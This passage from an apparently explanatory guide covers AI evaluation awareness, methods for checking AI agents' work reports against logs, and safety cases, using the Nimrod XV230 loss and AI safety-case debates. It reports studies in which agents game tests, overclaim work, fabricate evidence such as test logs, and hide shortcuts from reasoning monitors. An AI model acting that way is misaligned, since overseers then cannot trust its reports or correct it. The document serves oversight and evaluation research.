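If half of all unsafe models recognise a test and behave well until it ends, a pass loses about as much of its value as it did when the pump tester skipped half the dose tests. A supervisor could prevent the skipped tests by watching the tester, but watching an AI evaluation more closely does not help if the model has already recognised it.

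Recognizing a test can also cause a model to fail it. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along and do something it would not do to a real person. A failure on an obviously artificial test is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it seems, but it still needs an explanation.

A reader of a system card can start by finding out how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved better in those runs than in the others. This comparison can mislead, because the runs that make a model suspicious often use the crudest scenarios, which may tempt it less. Stronger evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, for example by repeating a task without its artificial details, or by replaying requests from real users. If the rate of bad behaviour stays level as the test becomes harder to recognise, a pass deserves more weight. If the rate climbs, the figure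 from the most realistic version is the best available guide to how the model will behave in use, though it may still be too low.

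## Judging work that AI agents report as done

AI models also carry out checks themselves and then record what they checked. The pump company might ask an AI agent to review the 200 files of its dosing software, and then file the agent's report with the release documents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. The model requests an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This can go on for hours before the model writes a final report to the user.

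The surrounding software also keeps an automatic log of every action the model requested and every result it received. The model writes the final report itself, and nothing ensures that the report matches the log. If the agent opened only 120 of the 200 files, the log will contain text from 120 files, but the agent could still report that it reviewed them all. That would be an overclaim, meaning a report of work that, according to the log, the agent did not do.

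This definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to mislead anyone or whether its review reached the right conclusion, so overclaims are much easier to count than lies. Researchers in Toronto had to stand in operating theatres to discover that nurses ticked boxes in advance, but someone checking an AI agent's work can compare its report with the log afterwards.

### Reviews that skipped files

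Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 1,140 pieces of work. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: looking for security risks in a billing service (100 files), reviewing the security of a company's cloud set-up (100 files), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's 519 planning documents into a plan for its next few weeks of work.

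They tested eight commercial models, each in its maker's own coding tool, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks about code. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. Every task was feasible, and the largest set of files took up 76 per cent of what the most limited commercial model could read at once.

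A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results the agent received. This standard is generous, because seeing one line of a 500-line file could be enough. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of untouched files. When the researchers repeated the judging eight times, the verdicts were unanimous for 91 per cent of the incomplete reviews.

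Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. They falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups as misleading, which together make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some agents gave a false impression of how much they had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had left 46 unopened and missed a defect in one of those. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file does not show the model what is in it.

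In other reports, the agent clearly stated what it had skipped. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Counting silence as misleading is debatable. A user who wants a one-page brief on security risks may not expect the agent to open every file, and a good human reviewer might go straight to the risky parts. But the agents had been asked about the scope of their reviews, so it is hard to excuse a report that doesn't mention the review was incomplete. Readers who disagree can use the stricter figure, that 52.8 per cent of incomplete reviews explicitly claimed to be complete.

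That stricter figure is the false pass rate of the claim "I read everything". Even if all 366 complete reviews made that claim, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47 per cent, would be true. The claim would therefore raise a reader's confidence that the agent had touched every file from 32 per cent to at most 47 per cent. If the report just doesn't mention a gap, that confidence rises to 37 per cent.

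These rates apply to demanding work, not to every job an agent does. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. The study used only five tasks, and developers have since released newer models. Evaluation awareness could also have affected the results, although the prompts contained no test-like wording.

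### Whether the skipped files mattered

An agent could skip a hundred unimportant files and still find everything that matters. To test whether this happened, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off or a backup job that reported success while failing. Before running the agents, they recorded every line a reviewer would need to see to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report the defect, and would stop reporting it once they fixed it.

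| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed were about 1.8 times as likely to miss a defect as agents that touched every file. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because agents would both review more completely and find more defects on easier tasks. In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when all the necessary lines had appeared in their results, and 1.8 per cent when any of those lines were missing.

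The agents that admitted to a gap missed the most defects. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot, so honesty probably didn't make the reviews worse. A partial review can still be poor when the agent reports it honestly, but the reader then knows which files someone else needs to look at.

Opening every file did not guarantee a thorough review either. Of the runs that did so, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. A company that required its agent to open every file could so record full compliance while most of its code went unread. Software tests have the same weakness when they run every line of a program without checking the results.

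Models sometimes missed an error even after reading the line that contained it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In some reports, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also claimed in these reports that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The researchers think the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. Comparing the report with a log would not reveal this problem, because the log would show that the model had received the whole file.

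### Splitting the work among several agents

One possible remedy for skipped files is to divide the files among several agents. Many coding tools let an agent start subagents, which are further copies of a model that each do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
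|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The reviews got much better with subagents, but the incomplete ones were more often misleading. This could be because the main agent has to describe work it did not do. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in other ways, since those that remain incomplete with subagents could be harder cases.

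Requiring subagents still made the reports more trustworthy overall, because the increase in complete reviews outweighed the rise in the false pass rate. About 276 of the 600 reports were misleading when subagents were forbidden, compared with about 183 when they were required. If reports of complete reviews never mentioned a gap, a report that mentioned none had a 48 per cent chance of describing a complete review when subagents were forbidden and a 69 per cent chance when they were required.

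### Passing tests that no honest solution can pass

An agent can also do all the work it reports and still mislead the reader about what it achieved. If the pump company asks an agent to make the dose tests pass, the agent might write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers. The report "All tests pass" would then be true, but the code would still calculate the wrong dose for other patients.

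*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI agents pass tests by cheating. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. In a one-off task, it changes a single expected answer, so a test that should require 4 might require 5. In a conflicting task, it adds a second test, so the same input must produce both 4 and 5. No program that follows the specification can pass, so the pass rate is also the false pass rate.

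The agents had instructions to stop and point out any flawed test. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on real software projects with many files, but only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained programming problems. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. Some counted how many times the test had called the program and changed the answer accordingly.

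*ImpossibleBench*'s changes left some test files in the larger tasks unable to run properly, so *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting tasks. Some results on those tasks may have had nothing to do with cheating, so the rates are approximate.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects on cheating. GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of one group of conflicting tasks with loose instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made honest work less successful. When agents could end the job by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the larger conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

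Results for newer models are mixed. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small coding tasks of the same kind and found that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Yet Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 43 per cent of the one-off tasks in *ImpossibleBench*'s set of short problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the cheating problem users reported earlier, but *CheatBench* (2026) finds cheating still common among leading agents across ten kinds of work. A cheating rate seems to depend on the task and its wording about as much as on the model, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence about the pump company's job.

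Some of this behaviour may not deserve to be called cheating, because the agents may have decided that passing the tests mattered more to the user. Ozer and Nti's agents were instructed to follow the specification, but also learned that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, the agents did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

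But an agent that makes that choice should tell the user. In Ozer and Nti's study, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their written reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27 per cent of the time. When Ghosh asked for a final report covering the changes and anything the user should know, all 55 agents that had cheated named the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they submitted the code without writing anything to the user.

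### Invented evidence

Asking the agent for proof, such as the output of the test run, may not help if the agent types that output into its report, because it may invent the output too.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports that users had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding assistants. In 86 of them, the assistant claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In 53, it produced forged evidence, such as a false test log. (One incident can fall into both groups.)

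In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer complained, the assistant said it had undone the change and that a comparison with the old version showed no differences, but the change was still there. In another case, an assistant that had caused a crash invented a history of edits that attributed the crash to something else.

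These cases show that invented evidence occurs in ordinary use, but not how often. People post on GitHub when something goes wrong, and nobody knows how many jobs went well. Annoyed users also wrote most of the descriptions, although Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed the incidents by hand.

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what makes false reporting more likely. They gave nine models pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added pressure, a reward, a conflict between goals or an easy opportunity to deceive. In some tasks a tool returned an explicit error message, and they checked whether the agent admitted the failure. GPT-5.6-Sol misled the user in 2.2 per cent of the neutral tool-use tasks and 36.8 per cent of the altered ones. In long jobs with several stages, the rate for Grok 4.5 rose from 3.1 to 99.6 per cent.

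Xu and colleagues wrote the altered tasks to provoke deception, so rates of deception in everyday use are probably lower than the higher figures. But the provocations would be familiar in many workplaces. One task threatened the agent with replacement if it missed a deadline. In another, the system checked only that the attachments were complete and accepted the agent's claim to have reviewed them. An agent that reports honestly in a trial without deadline pressure may therefore behave differently in the last week before a product launch.

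### When training acts on written reasoning

Logs sometimes include the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can be very useful, because a model may write that it can't solve the problem and will hard-code the answer. A developer may be tempted to penalise such remarks during training, hoping the model will stop taking shortcuts.

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what can happen when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

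Anyone monitoring only the model's words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably increased. If the suspicious features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence.

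The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. A reader should still give more weight to the actions and results in a log than to the reasoning. The surrounding software records the actions, but the model writes the reasoning, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does. Reasoning that contains no admission of cheating is therefore only weak evidence of honest work, though an open admission is still strong evidence of cheating.

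### Why agents might overclaim

A common explanation for why agents report work they haven't done is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by grading their attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever earned a high grade. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that convincingly claims to have read 200 files gets the same grade as one that read them all. An agent that admits it skipped 80 of them may get a lower grade.

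Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a monitor catches only some violations, training can favour breaking a rule whenever doing so earns more on average, after penalties, than following it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives 6 points for an honest partial review, 9 for a false claim of a full review that it doesn't catch, and 0 for one that it does. Overclaiming then earns more on average unless the grader catches at least a third of false claims. Baum adds that further training may make the agent better at avoiding detection, which would lower the catch rate and strengthen the incentive.

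Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce overclaims. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a good description of it, so training rewarded the description. Or the training tasks may have been so short that agents always finished them. In that case, "do the work" and "say the work is finished" would have earned the same reward every time, and the difference would appear only later, on long and tedious jobs.

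Some evidence supports the general idea. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, where succeeding honestly takes the most effort. The Google run is direct evidence that training pressure can change what a model discloses.

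But nobody has shown that this caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues say that testing it was beyond the scope of their study. Baum's argument is theoretical. A good test would be to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, give the grader the log for only one of them, and then compare how often each overclaims.

Other explanations remain possible. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that bad behaviour on different tasks tended to go together with overconfident answers about things like a made-up software tool. This could mean that some models generally tend to bluff, or that their developers had other priorities. Agents might also lose track of what they have read, but that would hardly explain a model that opened one proof and reported 240.

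The right fix depends on the cause. If graders rewarded good descriptions, developers should let graders compare reports with logs. If the training tasks were too easy to finish, developers should add tasks that an agent can't finish, and reward it for saying so. OpenAI did something similar after o3, training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out later, yet they gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Nobody knows how they would have done without that training, but it did not solve the problem.

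### Comparing a report with its log

To compare the two, a reader can break the report into separate claims about actions and look for the log entry that supports each one. For the pump software, the work might look like this:

| Claim in the report | What the log should contain | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 200 files" | Text from inside all 200 files | Lists of file names, or commands that process files without displaying them |
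| "All tests pass" | A full test run without failures, after the last edit | A run of only some tests, or an edit made after the run |
| "I fixed the low-battery alarm" | A change to the alarm code, and a test that failed before it and passed after it | Changes to the test, or code that handles the test's input as a special case |
| "I undid my change" | The command that undid it, and a later comparison showing no difference | A comparison that appears only in the report |

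The claim about reading files is the easiest to check, because a simple program can do it. The program should search the agent's logs for text from each file, as Smyth and colleagues did, and also measure how much of each file appears. It should include the logs of any subagents, or files they read will look unread. Any file whose text doesn't appear should go on a list for someone else to review.

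Vague verbs deserve special attention because "evaluated", "cross-checked" and "covered" can describe anything from reading a file line by line to seeing its name in a list. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. The reader should decide what action the verb implies and look for evidence that the agent did it, or ask the agent to say which files it opened and which lines it read.

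It can also help to ask the agent what it skipped and whether it wrote code specially to pass a test. Ghosh's results suggest that agents will often disclose a special case when someone asks for a full report. But the OverclaimBench agents made false claims in more than half of their incomplete reviews, even though they had to explain the scope of each review, so the answers also need checking against the log.

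Logs can be thousands of lines long, and another AI model can help to read them. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules, such as flagging any edit to a test file, caught only 27 of them. But those cheats were fairly plain special cases in short programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating attempts on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger software projects. So if an AI monitor finds no cheating in a large project like the pump software, that is only modest evidence that there was none, and someone should rerun the original tests on a fresh copy of the finished code.

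The comparison is only as reliable as the log. Ghosh kept the log where the agent could not change it and digitally signed each entry so that later alterations could be detected. The pump company should set up such a log before the agent starts, because a log that the agent could have edited is partly the agent's own account. If the company can give the hospital only the final report, the hospital should treat "I read all 200 files" as an unverified claim.

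## Judging a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from individual claims about the infusion pump to the conclusion that it is safe enough to use. A dose test, a signed checklist and an AI agent's log can each support one of those claims, but none of them contains that argument.

A small part of a safety case for the pump might look like this:

- Claim: the pump will not give a dangerous dose on an adult ward with trained nurses.
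- Argument: a dangerous dose can only come from a wrong calculation, a wrong entry or a motor that runs too fast, and the company has controlled all three.
- Evidence: dose tests against a pharmacist's table, a trial in which nurses typed in prescriptions, and measurements of the flow.

A checklist could contain the same evidence but would leave out the argument. When the argument is written down, a nurse can object to the word "only", because someone might also hang a bag of the wrong strength. Readers can use such objections to test link 1, whether the checks cover the hazards. The claim is also limited to one use, so a hospital that wants the pump for premature babies can see that the case doesn't apply.

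Britain adopted safety cases largely because lists of rules had worked poorly. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, traces the change to workplace safety law. Before 1974, that law consisted mostly of separate rules for each industry, which the government wrote after accidents and struggled to keep up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. In 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to use safety cases to show themselves, as well as the regulator, that their work was safe. Operators would have to think about the dangers to make that argument, whereas they could tick boxes without doing so.

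### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, described its last minutes in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. The cabin lost pressure within a minute, and the pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

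Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a valve during refuelling and got into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The duct and the valve were working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority says it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed, so mechanics could have done every maintenance check properly and still sent up an aircraft that was going to catch fire. The danger came from the design, which the manufacturers had changed in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

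New regulations in 2002 had required a safety case for every military aircraft to find and deal with dangers like this one. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

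The engineers recorded the hazards they found, and the measures that control them, in a hazard log. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, staff must close and mark a hazard that is no longer relevant, never delete it. An open hazard is therefore one that somebody still has to deal with, and an unclassified hazard is one whose risk nobody has rated. Haddon-Cave's executive summary reports that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified.

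At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team had not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ had sent someone inadequately briefed to the key meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable".

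According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Haddon-Cave accepted some doubt about where the fuel came from, but had no doubt that the duct ignited it. Whatever the cause, the open hazards and the unread reports were serious failings.

### How the safety case went wrong

The failure involved both link 1 and link 5 (whether someone dealt with the faults that the checks found). In the safety case, the engineers had listed the hot duct, which could start a fire, as a hazard, but they missed the most likely source of fuel, an overflow valve just in front of the bay. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could come out of that valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again through the joints. Even so, dealing properly with H73 could have prevented the accident,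 because fuel from any source needed something to ignite it.

The safety case also contained plain errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority sets out:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had equipment to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
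| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |

A mechanic could have corrected the first and third of these by looking in the bay, and a pilot could have corrected the second from memory. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, worked on the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The leak rate is also doubtful. If it covered all the couplings on an aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, which means more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night.

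Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if the aircraft had not changed, 30 years without such a fire would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the fleet would average fewer than about one every ten years. But the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, the RAF had been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. For only the 15 or so years after the refuelling change, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about one fire every five years.

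The assumption also shaped how people did the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes it as archaeology, in which people dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe and did little new analysis of where it might not be. A team working that way would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not the aircraft was safe, so the likelihood ratio of its conclusion was close to 1. QinetiQ signed the reports without reading them, so its signature added no further evidence.

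### Haddon-Cave's defects and the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated the review's list of twelve defects common in military safety cases:

- They were too long, written in obscure language, and cost far more than the risks justified.
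- The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and repaired it had little or no say.
- They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, relied on decades-old paperwork, and ignored the effects of age.
- People wrote them only to comply with a rule and set out to show that the aircraft was safe. Auditors looked at how they had produced the document and neglected what was in it, which then sat on a shelf.

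Length and jargon make errors in a safety case harder to find, but they don't make the case wrong. Assuming that the system is safe is more serious, because it affects which evidence the writer looks for. Haddon-Cave therefore proposed calling the documents "risk cases", to remind people that their job was to manage risk. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written within the services, with a major role for front-line staff.

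The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. It accepted "in principle" his recommendation to rename the safety case, but kept the old name. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* explains that "safety case" was widely used and well understood, and that a new term could cause confusion. The panel marked a related recommendation, for a single concise case for each aircraft type, as completed because the requirements were now in the regulations. It did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. Auditors made a similar mistake before the Buncefield explosion, when they checked only whether a safety system was in place.

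Some years later, the Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases too often contained evidence with nothing to connect it to the claim. The reforms may have helped, but they did not solve the problem.

### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A new name would not be enough to answer it. Her argument has four premises:

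1. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour, and tend to read ambiguous evidence as favourable too. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
2. Someone writing a safety case sets out to support the conclusion that the system is safe.
3. The system's designers already believe that conclusion, because they were trying to build something safe. A writer with the same aim will mostly repeat what they have already considered.
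4. A safety analyst therefore adds the most by taking the opposite aim and looking for ways the system could hurt someone.

If these premises are right, a company asked to argue that its product is safe will tend to produce a confident document whether or not the product is safe. A great deal of psychological research supports premise 1, so defenders of safety cases mostly dispute premise 2 or say that a good process can correct the bias.

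John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised Haddon-Cave that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should say where more work is needed. This is better because it forces the writer to name the risks. But a writer can be just as biased towards "controlled" as towards "safe". The ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable", which was already a statement about risk.

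Kelly's own answer relies more on critics. His article *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), which the Military Aviation Authority summarises, describes seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written after the design is final, when the only affordable response to a flaw is to explain why it doesn't matter. Another is an imbalance of skills, where many people can write a safety case but few can critique one. Kelly thinks the system depends on someone challenging the claims, and a written argument at least gives that person something to challenge. The Nimrod had an independent adviser for roughly this purpose, so Kelly's answer works only if the critic reads the document and has the standing to object.

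Defenders also say that Leveson offers a false choice, because a proper safety case starts with the search for hazards that she recommends. The Nimrod partly supports them, because its engineers looked for hazards and found the hot duct. Confirmation bias therefore can't fully explain the accident, though it may explain why so few people worried that H73 was still open.

Leveson seems to be right about what happens by default, when a company writes the safety case late and nobody with power wants bad news. The Nimrod safety case never had a capable critic involved early, so we can't tell from it whether safety cases also fail when they do have one. Leveson also complained that there was almost no evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, and the replies above offer arguments rather than measurements. A direct test would be to give two groups of engineers the same system with planted defects,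 ask one group to argue that it is safe and the other to find out how it could fail, and count the defects each group reports.

### Safety cases for AI

Two papers did much to bring safety cases into AI in 2024: *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in March, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues in October. Buhl and colleagues list four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. They see the flexibility of safety cases as a major advantage, because developers can change their methods as the technology changes, while a fixed list of tests would go out of date.

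For less capable models, a developer could use tests for dangerous abilities to argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. This inability argument can fail if the evaluators tried only feebly to draw out what the model could do. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model won't use those abilities to cause catastrophic harm, and these arguments are much harder to support.

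Clymer and colleagues anticipated Leveson's objection. They suggested that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave had used the same term to mean a replacement for the safety case.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases should be the main thing developers publish. Greenblatt worries that writing one puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, which is essentially Leveson's second premise. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt predicts that companies will write bad safety cases, that their staff will be less likely to look for evidence of risk, and that pointing out a bad safety case won't be enough to prompt strong action. Greenblatt would prefer that developers publish a risk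 report that assesses how dangerous their systems are, which could include a safety case and criticism of it. Greenblatt also thinks developers should say when they can no longer make a convincing safety case.

Anthropic's first risk report ran to 104 pages, but a commentary on it, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that some risks are missing and asks for a section called "Risks Not Considered". Such a section would also be useful in a safety case, because a reader can judge a stated reason for leaving something out but may not notice an unstated omission.

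Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. Their main objection is that many AI safety cases start too late, when developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found no serious problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during tests. They want developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about them, such as removing information about weapons from the training data, and continue the record until the model goes out of use.

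They also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Some papers consider only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only when it reaches that threshold. Considering only catastrophes is partly a choice of scope, and a safety case limited to them can be sound, but a reader may mistake it for evidence that the model is safe in every other way.

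The objection about timing is convincing, but the comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers can usually calculate how a change to a wing will affect its strength, but developers know far less about how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so a careful record of their decisions can't replace good tests. A record that covers a model's whole life could also become very long, which was one of the faults Haddon-Cave found.

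In two places, Feakins and colleagues are harder on their opponents than the evidence warrants. They dismiss risk cases partly because the Ministry of Defence rejected them, but the ministry's stated objection was that the name might confuse people. They also present Greenblatt as saying that safety cases are not useful, although Greenblatt would include one in the risk report. They reply to Greenblatt that a good safety case already consists of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. If developers worked that way, the two sides would disagree about little except the name. But Greenblatt is predicting what companies will actually do, and Feakins and colleagues don't rebut that prediction by describing good practice.

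### Listing the reasons an argument might fail

A more practical response to confirmation bias is to make the writer record doubts. Safety engineers call a reason that an argument might fail a defeater. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a method in which confidence in a claim grows as people investigate its defeaters and rule them out. It distinguishes three kinds, and the Nimrod can illustrate each. Suppose a safety case claims that fuel won't reach the hot duct, and the evidence is a record showing that couplings rarely leak.

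- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, mechanics may have found fuel in the bay.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as another log showing a leak every fortnight.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it proves the claim. Even if the couplings never leaked, fuel could still come in from the overflow valve.

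The undercutting kind is the easiest to miss because all the evidence can be accurate. Better leak data would never have revealed the problem with the valve.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined an argument that a model could not give serious help with cyberattacks, and proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but trying to could still improve the safety case. They also used a panel of language models to estimate the probability that parts of the argument were true. This makes the estimates easier to repeat, but the models' errors are probably correlated.

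Listing defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might be wrong, can become box-ticking too. A writer can list ten easy doubts, answer them all, and leave out the one that matters. The list is more convincing if someone outside the project added to it, if some doubts remain open, and if at least one led the developer to change the system.

### Questions to ask about a safety case

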